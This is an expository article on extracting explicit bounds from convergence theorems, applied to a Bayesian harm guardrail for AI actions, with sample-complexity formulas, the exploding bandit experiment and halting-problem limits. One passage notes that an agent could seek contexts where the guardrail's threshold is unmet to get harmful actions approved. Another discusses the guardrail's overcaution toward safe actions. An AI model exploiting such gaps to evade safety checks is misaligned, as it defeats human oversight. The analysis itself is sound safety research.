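# Extracting explicit bounds from safety and convergence theorems that only assert a threshold exists

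## What a guarantee with an unspecified threshold says

A convergence theorem shows that a quantity approaches a limit, such as an error that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use these theorems to argue that a system will become accurate, honest or safe. Many of the theorems guarantee good behaviour "for all sufficiently large" amounts of time, data, computing power or caution, without specifying how large is sufficient. The *threshold* is the value beyond which the good behaviour holds. A theorem that proves a threshold exists but gives no way to calculate one is a *guarantee without a bound*.

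Sometimes a mathematician can recover the missing number from the proof. The methods come mostly from *proof mining*, a branch of mathematical logic, and from constructive mathematics, in which proving that something exists requires giving a way to find it. Using either first requires knowing what the theorem guarantees and what kind of number is missing.

### The quantifier form of convergence

Take the sentence "for every tolerance there is a time after which the error stays below it". Write eₙ for the error at time n and ε (epsilon) for the tolerance. In logical notation the sentence becomes

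∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀n ≥ N: eₙ < ε

Convergence means that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a threshold N, a whole number such that the error is smaller than ε at every time n ≥ N. In symbols, this statement begins ∀ε ∃N, where the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for all" and "there exists". A function that gives a valid N for each ε is a *rate of convergence*.

Because ∃N comes after ∀ε, the threshold may depend on the tolerance, and it usually grows as the tolerance shrinks. The same N must work for all later times, since ∃N comes before ∀n. A theorem with "∀N ∃n ≥ N" in place of "∃N ∀n ≥ N" would guarantee only that the error falls below ε infinitely often, and the error could rise above ε in between.

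The limit of a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … is often unknown, so the error can't be measured directly. Mathematicians then compare the terms with each other and require |aₙ − aₘ| < ε for all n and m from N onwards. *Metastable convergence theorems* (Avigad, Dean and Rute, 2011) defines a bound on the rate of convergence in this way.

In both versions, any number larger than a valid threshold is also valid. An overestimate of N is therefore as correct as the smallest N, though less useful. The logician Ulrich Kohlenbach, who developed proof mining in its present form, gives this as one reason why the method suits analysis so well. He explains in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining* (2022) that in analysis an upper bound on the number sought can usually replace the number itself.

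Most of the difficulty comes from the last quantifier, ∀n ≥ N. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an AI system's error rate will eventually stay below 1 per cent. The theorem is consistent with an error rate of 50 per cent over the first million steps, or over the first trillion. A finite record cannot confirm a proposed threshold either, because the error might rise again after the record ends. By contrast, "for every n there is a prime larger than n" has the shorter form ∀∃, and a computer can test candidates one at a time and stop at the first that works. A search for N generally has no such stopping point.

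### Four senses of "having a bound"

For the sequence 1/n, a term is below ε exactly when n is above 1/ε, so the first whole number above 1/ε is a threshold. For ε = 0.01, it is 101. Here a threshold exists, an algorithm can compute it, a formula gives it, and it is small enough to reach in practice. People conflate these four properties because simple examples have all of them, but slightly more complex examples can have some without the others.

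We can prove that a sequence converges without knowing when it gets close to its limit. Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let aₙ be 0 if every even number from 4 up to 2n is such a sum, and 1 otherwise. Anyone can compute aₙ for a given n by checking cases. If the conjecture is true, the sequence is always 0. If it is false, the sequence changes to 1 at the first exception and stays there. The sequence converges either way, so a threshold for ε = ½ exists, but nobody knows whether it is at the start of the sequence or at the first exception.

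Goldbach's conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the proof of a weaker version in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this version, the two summands need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Alexander Mangerel had proved it in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra removed both that assumption and the restriction to sufficiently large numbers. When a theorem with this restriction gives an explicit threshold, a computer can in principle check the finitely many remaining cases, but without a threshold nobody knows where the checking could stop.

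An algorithm that outputs the Goldbach threshold exists, because the threshold is a single number and every number has a program that prints it. But this doesn't help us find the threshold, since we don't know which program is right. Computability only becomes interesting when one method has to work for many inputs. A *computable bound* is therefore a bound that some algorithm outputs from stated inputs, such as the tolerance and the terms of the sequence.

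Even a very simple convergence theorem can lack a computable bound. Every sequence that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1 converges, but Avigad and colleagues point out that one cannot in general compute a rate of convergence from the sequence, since it may look like a constant run of zeros and then climb to 1. An algorithm must output a threshold N after reading finitely many terms. If those terms are all zeros, then whatever N it outputs, another sequence starts with the same terms and jumps to 1 after N.

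An algorithm can also exist where no informative formula does. L. E. J. Brouwer and Arend Heyting asked whether the digits 0123456789 ever occur in a row in the decimal expansion of π. If someone had proved indirectly that they do, a program that reads the digits in order until the string appears would have been a valid algorithm for finding it. But until the program finished, nobody would have known whether it would take an hour or a million years. An *explicit bound*, a formula into which one can put numbers, is more useful because it gives the size of the threshold in advance.

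The string does occur. Entry *A101815* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives its first position as decimal place 17,387,594,880. Before the discovery, people had thought that they might never know whether it occurred, according to the MaRDI portal's summary of *Brouwer-Heyting sequences converge*, a 1998 article by the mathematician Jonathan Borwein. The logician Richard Zach stated his conclusion in the title of a blog post, *Intuitionists need new examples*. An unknown threshold may simply be one that nobody has calculated yet.

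Finally, an explicit bound can be too weak to be useful. The sequence 1/log₂ n converges to 0, and its terms are below ε once n exceeds 2^(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, that takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁰, which would take a machine running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. A *vacuous bound* is an explicit bound so weak that it gives no information about any system that anyone could build or run. In a passage that Kohlenbach quotes, the logician Georg Kreisel argues that for actual applications the difference between linear and exponential matters more than the difference between exponential and not computable at all.

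### How a proof can leave out the number

It may seem odd that anyone can prove that a number exists without learning something about it. Three kinds of argument do this routinely.

One is the case split on an undecided question. The textbook example, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, is a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, so this is an example instead. One of the two pairs must work, but the argument doesn't show which. (A direct example is √2 to the power log₂ 9, which equals 3.) The proof that the Goldbach sequence converges uses the same kind of case split.

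J. E. Littlewood's 1914 proof about prime numbers also splits into two cases. He showed that the number of primes up to n, which was below a standard estimate called li(n) in all the tables of the time, overtakes the estimate and falls behind it again infinitely often. One case assumes the Riemann hypothesis is true and the other assumes it is false. For over a century nobody could say which case applied. AI produced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. On 20 November *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that mathematicians were racing to verify it and that a human proof was emerging as well. If either proof holds, the case where the hypothesis is false can be dropped, and a bound need only come from the case where it is true.

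Proof by contradiction is more common. Take again a sequence that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1, and suppose that it has no threshold for ε = 0.1. Then after every point in time, however late, the sequence still has a rise of at least 0.1 ahead of it. Wait for one such rise, then for another that begins after it, and so on. Eleven of them would lift the sequence by at least 1.1, which is impossible. So a threshold exists. The argument limits the number of rises to ten and leaves their timing entirely open. (The count of rises is still worth having, and weaker kinds of bound, such as a rate of metastability, rely on it.)

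Compactness arguments, in the broad sense, produce a single threshold for a whole family of systems. Suppose there were no shared threshold. Then for every N the family would contain a system S_N with no threshold of N or less. Some constructions, such as the ultraproduct in logic, combine S₁, S₂, S₃, … into one idealised limit system, which has every property (of a suitable logical form) that all but finitely many of the S_N share. For any given number, all but finitely many of the S_N lack a threshold that small, so the limit system has no threshold at all. If one can prove that the limit system must have a threshold, this is a contradiction, and a shared threshold exists. The proof gives no bound on its size, because it relies on an infinite object that nobody can compute with.

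For example, Gabriel Conant proved that a subset of a finite group is close to a union of shifted copies of a subgroup if it avoids a certain ordered pattern of length k. The number of copies needed to cover the whole group is at most some n, which depends only on k and the permitted error. Conant's proof used an ultraproduct and gave no value for n. Conant later found explicit bounds by a different, finite argument, and *Logical metatheorems for abstract spaces axiomatized in positive bounded logic II* (Kohlenbach, Neri and Wei, 2026) extracts explicit bounds for a more general version. So a proof that gives no number is weak evidence that no reasonable number exists.

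### Existence for a constructive mathematician

Not every mathematician has accepted pure existence proofs. When David Hilbert used one in 1890 to show that certain algebraic systems have finite sets of generators, Paul Gordan is supposed to have replied, "That is not Mathematics. That is Theology." Hermann Weyl later remarked that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

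Constructive mathematicians read "there exists" as "we can construct" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Mathematics*, 1997). To prove that an x with some property exists, they must give an algorithm that computes such an x and confirms that it has the property. To prove something for all x, they must give a method that works on any x. A constructive proof of convergence must therefore contain a procedure that turns each ε into an N, and this procedure is a rate of convergence.

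Some ordinary theorems can no longer be proved constructively. A constructive mathematician cannot assert that the Goldbach sequence converges, since that would require an N for ε = ½, and anyone who had this N could settle the conjecture by checking the even numbers up to 2N. The classical proof relies on a principle that classical mathematicians take for granted, that every sequence of zeros and ones either consists only of zeros or contains a 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no algorithm can decide which alternative holds for every computable sequence.

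Getting a number does not always require rewriting the proof constructively. Kohlenbach shows that a proof of convergence can use a fair amount of classical reasoning and still give a computable rate. For example, it may assume "P or not P" whenever P is a negated statement. A constructive rewrite can even make the number worse. In one problem about approximating functions by polynomials, Kohlenbach's analysis of the standard classical proofs gave better constants than other researchers had obtained from a fully constructive treatment. The constructive reading is best used to help locate the steps where the numerical information gets lost.

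### Kreisel, Kohlenbach and Tao

The tools for recovering that information came from Hilbert's attempt in the 1920s to prove, by elementary and finite reasoning, that the infinite methods of modern mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed in 1931 that this could not work as planned, but by then logicians had learned a good deal about how to transform proofs. In the early 1950s Kreisel proposed using these transformations in mathematics. Kohlenbach and Oliva cite his guiding question: what more do we know when we have proved a theorem by restricted means than when we merely know that it is true? Kreisel's answer was that the proof may also contain a bound or an algorithm, which a logician can "unwind" from it.

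Kreisel's first example, meant for teaching, was the rising bounded sequence described earlier. His first substantial example was Littlewood's theorem, in 1951.

*Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) lists further successes with Artin's solution of Hilbert's seventeenth problem (Kreisel, 1957 and 1978), the Thue–Siegel–Roth theorem on approximating numbers by fractions (Kreisel and Macintyre, 1982; Luckhardt, 1989) and van der Waerden's theorem in combinatorics (Girard, 1987). The long gaps between these dates suggest that the method was hard to apply, even for experts.

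Kohlenbach took up the programme in the late 1980s and shifted its focus from number theory and algebra, Kreisel's main areas, to analysis, where convergence theorems are common. Kohlenbach also built the work on the functional interpretation, Gödel's translation of a proof into functions that supply the objects the theorem says exist. Later general theorems guarantee that a bound can be extracted from whole classes of proofs. Kohlenbach adopted the name "proof mining" for this more systematic version, as *Proof Theory* (2017) recounts.

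Terence Tao reached some of the same ideas from outside logic. In *Norm convergence of multiple ergodic averages for commuting transformations*, Tao (2007) proved that certain long-run averages converge by proving an equivalent statement about finite systems, which requires stability only over a finite stretch of any requested length. Tao called this "metastability", a word that Jennifer Chayes had suggested. Kohlenbach then pointed out that logicians already knew this way of transforming convergence statements, and Tao thanks Kohlenbach in a footnote. According to Kohlenbach, Tao had rediscovered special cases of Kreisel's method and even used the same introductory example, the rising bounded sequence.

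Proof miners have since worked through large parts of optimisation, fixed point theory and ergodic theory (the study of long-run averages). They have recently turned to probability theory, and *Proof mining and probability theory* (2024) helps supply the logical foundations for that work. This matters a good deal for alignment, because guarantees about learning systems usually hold only with probability one or close to it.

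## Finding what the threshold depends on: a Bayesian guardrail

One guarantee of this kind concerns a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an AI system's proposed action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, since that would require knowing exactly how the world works. To get around this, Yoshua Bengio's February 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggested an AI that keeps many hypotheses about the world, weighs them by their plausibility given the data, and rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. As long as the correct hypothesis counts as plausible, the guardrail will block any action that would cause such harm.

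In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems. Their guarantee for independent data holds after some number N of observations, but they give no value for N. Before looking for a value, we need to know what N depends on. We can usually find this in a theorem's proof, though it can be unclear from the theorem's wording.

### The most cautious plausible theory

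A *theory* here is a probability distribution over possible observations, such as what happens next when an agent takes a certain action in a certain state. The list of theories is countable, meaning that it is finite or its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One theory on the list, τ* (tau star), is true, meaning that each observation is drawn independently from it.

The AI starts with a *prior*, a probability for each theory before any data arrive. After t observations, it updates the probability of each theory τ to a *posterior* p(τ), which is proportional to the prior times the probability that τ gave to the observed data. Each theory also gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action in a context x will cause harm. The *cautious theory* c is the one with the largest product p(τ) × h(τ), so it has to be fairly plausible and give a fairly high probability of harm. The guardrail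 blocks the action if h(c) is above a chosen limit.

This can go wrong when there is little data. Suppose the true theory has posterior 0.1 and assigns a 50 per cent chance of harm, while a rival has posterior 0.8 and assigns 7 per cent. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.056 for the rival, so the rival becomes the cautious theory. A guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent then allows an action that has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm.

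Two propositions show that such failures eventually stop. By Proposition 3.1, the posterior of the true theory almost surely (with probability one) tends to 1, and there is an N such that the true theory is more probable than any other from N observations onwards. By Proposition 3.3, there is also almost surely an N such that h(c) ≥ h(τ*) from N observations onwards, so the guardrail may still overestimate the harm but no longer underestimates it. Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that no two listed theories are the same distribution.

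Bengio and colleagues state that they do not address the rate of convergence, and the question remains open in the work that followed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats its accuracy claims as asymptotic in data and computation and leaves finite-sample corrections out of scope.

The number gets lost in the proof of Proposition 3.1, which relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob's theorem imagines that someone draws the true theory at random from the prior. It then shows that the posterior converges to the truth except, perhaps, for a set of true theories whose total prior probability is zero. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, describes this exception as the theorem's limitation. It does no damage here, because a theory with a positive prior cannot belong to a set of prior probability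 zero. But the argument works by ruling out exceptions, and at no point does it compare the true theory with a particular rival to see how fast the rival falls behind. (For a closely related theorem of Lévy's, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, identify when computable rates exist.)

### One threshold for every context

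Proposition 3.3 mentions the context x but does not make clear whether N may depend on it. The proposition could mean that each context has its own threshold (∀x ∃N) or, more strongly, that a single threshold works for all contexts (∃N ∀x). The weaker guarantee would be much less useful, because an AI system can face an astronomical number of contexts, and an agent that wanted a harmful action approved could look for a context whose threshold was still far from being reached.

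The proof is short enough to check. Take the N from Proposition 3.1, after which the true theory has the highest posterior. At any later time,

p(τ*) h(c) ≥ p(c) h(c) ≥ p(τ*) h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because the true theory is at least as probable as c. The second holds because c has the largest product of all the theories. Dividing both ends by p(τ*) gives h(c) ≥ h(τ*), which is the proposition.

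The context enters only through h, and h appears only after N is fixed. Proposition 3.1 is about observations and does not involve harm. So one N works for every context, and the stronger reading is correct. The same N also works for every definition of harm, including one written after the data are in. The exceptional set behind the "almost surely" is also the same for every context, so the exceptions can't accumulate as the number of contexts grows.

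If a rival is more probable than the true theory at some moment, even slightly, one can always choose harm probabilities that make the guardrail underestimate. As in the example above, the rival's harm probability is set slightly below the true one, but high enough that multiplying it by the rival's own probability still gives the larger product. The threshold that covers every context and every definition of harm is therefore exactly the time from which no rival is more probable than the true theory. For one particular context, the guardrail may be safe much sooner.

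The second inequality holds even before N, so it limits the size of the early errors. Dividing it by p(c) gives h(c) ≥ h(τ*) · p(τ*)/p(c). In the example the true theory was one eighth as probable as its rival, so the estimate could not fall below one eighth of 50 per cent, or 6.25 per cent.

### What the threshold does depend on

The same check applies to every other object the theorem mentions. If the proof fixes the object before choosing N, then N may depend on it.

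First, N depends on the data drawn. "Almost surely there is an N" allows each infinite sequence of data to have its own N. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and the only rival is a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Ten heads in a row make the rival about 357 times as likely as the truth, and a fair coin produces such a run once in 1,024 tries. Longer misleading runs are rarer but always possible, so no number chosen in advance works for every sequence. Such a number can hold only with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. The user also cannot confirm from the data that N has passed, because that would require knowing which theory is true.

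The prior also matters, although this is easy to miss in theorems about limits, because with enough data the prior no longer affects how fast errors die out. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that it can still affect the number of observations needed for a given accuracy. In one of their examples, one coin never lands heads and the other does so with a small probability ε. One of the coins has a small prior probability α, and the target error rate is α/10. If the improbable coin is the one that sometimes lands heads, roughly 1/ε flips are enough. If it is the one that never lands heads, roughly ln(1/α)/ε flips are needed, because only a long run without heads can make up for the low prior.

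If the true theory's prior is zero, there may be no threshold. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true coin is fair but the prior is split evenly between two biased coins, which we can take to land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore follows a random walk, and almost surely each theory gets arbitrarily far ahead of the other infinitely many times.

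Finally, N depends on the true theory and its rivals. Bengio and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the odds between the truth and a rival is a sum of independent steps. The average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A rival that resembles the truth has a small average step, so the odds against it grow slowly. They add that the central limit theorem would give rates if the variances of the steps had a common finite bound. But the theorem only describes a limit, so getting an actual number would require a version with an explicit error term.

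### A number for finitely many theories

A different measure of similarity gives a number with less effort and needs no assumption about variances. The *overlap* of two theories, also called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is

ρ = Σ √(P(z) Q(z))

where P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities that they give to the observation z, and the sum runs over all possible observations. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) The overlap is 1 if the theories are identical and 0 if no observation is possible under both. For n independent observations the overlaps multiply, which gives ρⁿ.

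Suppose there are K theories with equal priors, and every rival's overlap with the true theory is at most ρ < 1. For a given rival, let Rₙ be the probability it assigned to the first n observations divided by the probability the true theory assigned to them. Because the priors are equal, the rival's posterior probability is at least as high as the true theory's exactly when Rₙ ≥ 1.

Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. A nonnegative quantity with average A reaches 1 with probability at most A. We apply this to the square root of Rₙ, which reaches 1 exactly when Rₙ does but has a much smaller average. The average of Rₙ itself can be 1, which would make the bound useless. The average of √(Q(z)/P(z)) under the true probabilities P(z) is the sum of √(P(z) Q(z)), which is the overlap. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

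1. After n observations, a given rival has caught up with probability at most ρⁿ.
2. There are fewer than K rivals, so the probability that any of them has caught up is at most Kρⁿ.
3. The guarantee must hold at every time from N onwards. Adding up Kρⁿ for n = N, N + 1, N + 2 and so on gives Kρᴺ/(1 − ρ).
4. This is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(K/(δ(1 − ρ))) / ln(1/ρ)

From that N onwards, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory ranks above every rival, so the guardrail does not underestimate harm in any context. Birgé (2014), in *About the non-asymptotic behaviour of Bayes estimators*, states the inequality from the first step as part of a more general lemma and applies it to a similar problem with a countable set of theories.

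With K = 1,024 theories, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, the formula gives about 1,600 observations. With ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ it gives about 3 × 10¹⁰. The number of theories and the failure probability appear only inside a logarithm, so they matter little. Doubling the number of theories in the first case adds about 70 observations. The distance between ρ and 1 matters far more, because the formula divides by ln(1/ρ), which is close to 1 − ρ when ρ is close to 1.

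The third step is wasteful, since it adds up failures at different times as if they never coincided. Ville's inequality, which Bengio and colleagues use for their results on dependent data, does better. It applies to a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. The square root of Rₙ is one, because each new observation multiplies its expected value by the overlap. According to Ville's inequality, the probability that it reaches 1 at any time from N onwards is no more than its average at time N. So a rival is level or ahead at some time after N with probability at most ρᴺ, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) disappears, and

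N ≥ ln(K/δ) / ln(1/ρ)

is enough. For ρ = 0.99 this lowers the number from about 1,600 to about 1,150.

Unequal priors are not much harder. If the true theory has prior p₀, the same argument works with

N ≥ (½ ln K + ½ ln(1/p₀) + ln(1/δ)) / ln(1/ρ)

which agrees with the previous formula when p₀ = 1/K. Bengio suggested a prior that favours short hypotheses, for instance one proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down. If the truth has a prior of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then with K = 1,024, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99 the threshold is about 4,250 observations. A prior of less than one in 10³⁰ thus makes the wait less than four times as long as equal priors do.

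Using any of these formulas requires a value for ρ, which is defined in terms of the unknown truth. The usual solution is to take the largest overlap between any two theories on the list. For 1,024 theories, that means comparing 523,776 pairs, which a computer can do as long as it can calculate each overlap. The result may be larger than necessary, but it doesn't depend on anything unknown.

### Rivals that are almost right

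Two theories can have an overlap as high as 1 − 10⁻⁹ when they disagree only about something rare. Suppose they agree about everything except one kind of situation, which comes up in a fraction r of all observations, and their predictions for that situation have no outcomes in common. Their overlap is then 1 − r, so an overlap of 0.99 means they disagree about one observation in a hundred, and an overlap of 1 − 10⁻⁹ means they disagree about one in a billion. Theories that differ only about a rare disaster overlap this closely, and they are the most important ones for a guardrail to distinguish.

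No improvement to the proof can remove this delay, because the two theories fit the data equally well until the rare situation comes up. If it comes up once in a billion observations, it takes about 4.6 billion observations to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, prove a lower limit on the number of observations needed. To tell two equally probable distributions apart with an error rate of at most δ, any method needs at least ¼ ln(1/(2δ))/ln(1/ρ) observations, provided that δ is no more than 1/32. The limit applies to the guardrail because picking the more probable of two theories is one such method. The table compares this limit with the two upper bounds for δ = 0.01. The upper bounds are for 1,024 theories with equal priors, and the lower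 limit applies whenever the list contains two theories with the given overlap, either of which might be true.

| Overlap ρ | Enough, adding up over times | Enough, with Ville's inequality | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 132 | 110 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,607 | 1,148 | 98 |
| 0.999 | 18,400 | 11,500 | 980 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁸ |

The lower limit grows without bound as ρ approaches 1. So even for a list of just two theories, no single N works for all pairs. Any bound has to depend on how far apart the theories are, but Proposition 3.1 only requires them to be different.

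An infinite list has much the same problem. Suppose each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as a coin flip does. After N observations there are finitely many possible records, and each puts one theory, or a finite number of tied theories, in the lead. So only finitely many theories can be in the lead at time N, and if the true theory is any of the infinitely many others, N is too small. Each theory on the list has its own threshold, valid with probability 1 − δ if that theory is true, but someone who doesn't know which theory is true needs a single threshold that covers them all, and there isn't one.

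The argument from the previous section can give a finite N even with infinitely many theories. If the k-th theory has prior 2⁻ᵏ and every rival has an overlap of at most ρ with the truth, the square roots of the priors add up to about 2.4, and the resulting N does not depend on K. The difficulty is that infinitely many distributions on a finite set of outcomes must include some that are arbitrarily close to each other.

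One response is to settle for a weaker result that doesn't require separating the true theory from its closest rivals. Birgé shows that after n observations, nearly all of the posterior lies on theories within a distance of k/√n from the truth, where k depends on the true theory's prior and on how many rivals lie near it. This only partly solves the guardrail's problem, because two theories can make very similar predictions about ordinary observations but completely different predictions about harm in a rare context.

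The guardrail's caution can sometimes make up for missing data. If two theories are equally probable and differ only about a rare situation, the product p(τ) × h(τ) is larger there for the one that predicts more harm. The guardrail therefore uses that theory's prediction even before the situation has come up. This stops working when the theory that predicts less harm has a sufficiently higher prior and gives harm a small but nonzero probability.

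### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated *bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine without knowing how well each one pays. Their version has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts with equal priors on them.

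Harm occurs when a single reward exceeds a certain level, which makes the bandit explode and ends the episode. The researchers set this level near the average reward of the best arm to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at each limit on the estimated probability of harm.

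They compared the guardrail of Proposition 3.3 with three others. One averaged the harm probability over all theories, weighting each by its posterior. Another "cheated" by using the true theory. The third came from their result for dependent data and used the highest harm probability among a set of credible theories, which grows as the parameter α shrinks.

The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many when it allowed a 10 per cent chance of harm per step, because 25 steps at that risk lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. The averaging guardrail also had no explosions at low limits and frequent ones at higher limits. It generally earned less reward than the cheating one.

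The experiment violated the assumptions behind the guardrail of Proposition 3.3. The agent changes its choices as it learns, so its observations are neither independent nor drawn from one fixed distribution. Some theories are also duplicates. For example, two theories that differ only in whether a certain feature counts are equivalent if none of the ten arms has that feature. The guardrail was still about as conservative as the guardrail for dependent data with a small α, which rejected almost all actions and so had few explosions and little reward.

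An episode is probably too short for the proposition's threshold to matter, so this isn't evidence that the proposition survives without its assumptions. Two theories that differ in one feature disagree by 1 about the average reward of every arm with that feature, which gives an overlap of about 0.88 on those arms, and they agree about the other arms. If the agent pulled arms at random and half of them had the feature, the overall overlap would be about 0.94. Even with independent data, the bound from Ville's inequality would then require about 190 observations, and an episode has 25. The duplicates matter less. Their overlap of 1 would make the bound infinite, but they also predict the same harm, so one can merge them into a single theory.

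The low number of explosions more likely comes from how the guardrail chooses its cautious theory. At the start of an episode all 1,024 theories are equally probable, so the guardrail chooses the one that gives harm the highest probability. As data arrive, a theory that gives harm a high probability can lose much of its posterior probability and still have the largest product of the two, particularly if the true probability of harm is small.

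This excess caution has a threshold of its own, and that threshold does depend on the context. The cautious theory is certain to be the true one once every rival's posterior, as a fraction of the truth's, is below the true harm probability h(τ*). By the same argument as before, this takes

N ≥ (ln(K/δ) + ½ ln(1/h(τ*))) / ln(1/ρ)

observations. With K = 1,024, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of harm needs about 1,840 observations, compared with about 1,150 for the guarantee against underestimates. As the true chance of harm approaches zero, the number grows without limit. An action that is perfectly safe may never get approval. The true theory's product is then exactly zero, so any rival that gives harm a positive probability beats it, however implausible that rival has become. Bengio and colleagues list the bounding of this overcaution as the first of their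 open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

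## Testing whether a computable bound can exist

For a finite list of theories, we could find the guardrail's missing bound by replacing one step of the proof. For some other theorems, no algorithm can compute a bound, and a few tests can reveal this before anyone tries to extract one. For each test, we have to decide which inputs the algorithm receives, because a bound that is impossible to compute from some inputs can be easy to compute from others.

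### Reduction to the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it halts or runs forever. If such an algorithm existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, so the answer would be wrong. Therefore, if a bound would let us solve the halting problem, no algorithm can compute that bound.

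The standard example is a *Specker sequence*, which the logician Ernst Specker constructed in 1949. According to *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016), Turing had already observed in 1937, without proof, that such sequences exist. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let aₙ be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every program i ≤ n that halts within n steps. For example, if only programs 2 and 5 out of the first hundred halt within a hundred steps, then a₁₀₀ = 1/4 + 1/32. Each aₙ can be computed by running the first n programs for n steps each. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it converges.

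Now suppose that an algorithm computes a rate of convergence for this sequence. We could then find out whether program i halts:

1. Compute a threshold N for the tolerance 2⁻ⁱ, and raise it to i if it is smaller. From N onwards, any two terms differ by less than 2⁻ⁱ.
2. Run program i for N steps.
3. If it has halted, answer "halts". If not, answer "never halts".

The answer "never halts" is correct because if program i halted after step N, the sequence would rise by 2⁻ⁱ, and the threshold rules out a rise that large. An algorithm that computed a rate would therefore let us solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

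The argument needs infinitely many tolerances, one for each program, because a single threshold is always computable, as in the Goldbach example.

The limit of a Specker sequence is not computable, but Neri and Powell (2022), in *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities*, prove that even a sequence with a computable limit can lack a computable rate of convergence. In a version of their example, bₙ is 1/i, where i is the smallest number up to n such that program i halts after exactly n steps, and bₙ is 0 if there is no such i. Each program halts at most once, so for any given k only finitely many terms are 1/k or larger, and the sequence converges to 0. A computable rate would again tell us how long to wait for each program to halt, which would solve the halting problem. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, conclude that whether a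 rate is computable depends on how predictable the sequence is, not on how fast it converges.

To test a theorem this way, we try to build systems that satisfy its assumptions and whose behaviour depends on whether a certain program halts. Avigad and colleagues do this for a theorem about long-run averages. We can picture a point that moves round a loop by the same distance at every step, and record the fraction of time it spends in the left half. If the distance is zero, the fraction is always 0 or 1. If the distance is 2⁻ʲ of the loop, the fraction tends to ½, but getting close takes on the order of 2ʲ steps.

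Their system has infinitely many loops, one for each program. The points on loop i move by a distance of roughly 2⁻ʲ if program i halts after j steps, and stay still if it never halts. We can compute this distance to any accuracy without knowing whether the program halts, because running it for k steps gives the distance to within about 2⁻ᵏ. The system is therefore computable, but the rate at which its averages converge is not. The construction relies on the loops staying separate. Avigad and colleagues prove that a computable rate exists for *ergodic* systems, which do not split into separate parts in this way.

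### Data that look settled

The rising sequence discussed earlier starts like a constant run of zeros and then climbs to 1. In *Metastable convergence theorems*, Avigad and colleagues point out that its rate of convergence is not even *continuous* in the data, which means that no finite part of the sequence determines the rate. We can test another theorem for the same problem by taking a system it covers, choosing a time, and looking for a second covered system that produces the same data up to that time but misbehaves later. If we can always find one, no method can compute a threshold from the data.

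This test works for a single tolerance and rules out even methods with unlimited computing power, but it only applies to methods that treat the system as a black box. Someone who can read the system's code might do better, so the two tests are worth combining. For example, a sequence that is 0 until program i halts and 1 from then on has short, readable code, but an algorithm that computed the threshold for ε = ½ from that code, for every i, would solve the halting problem.

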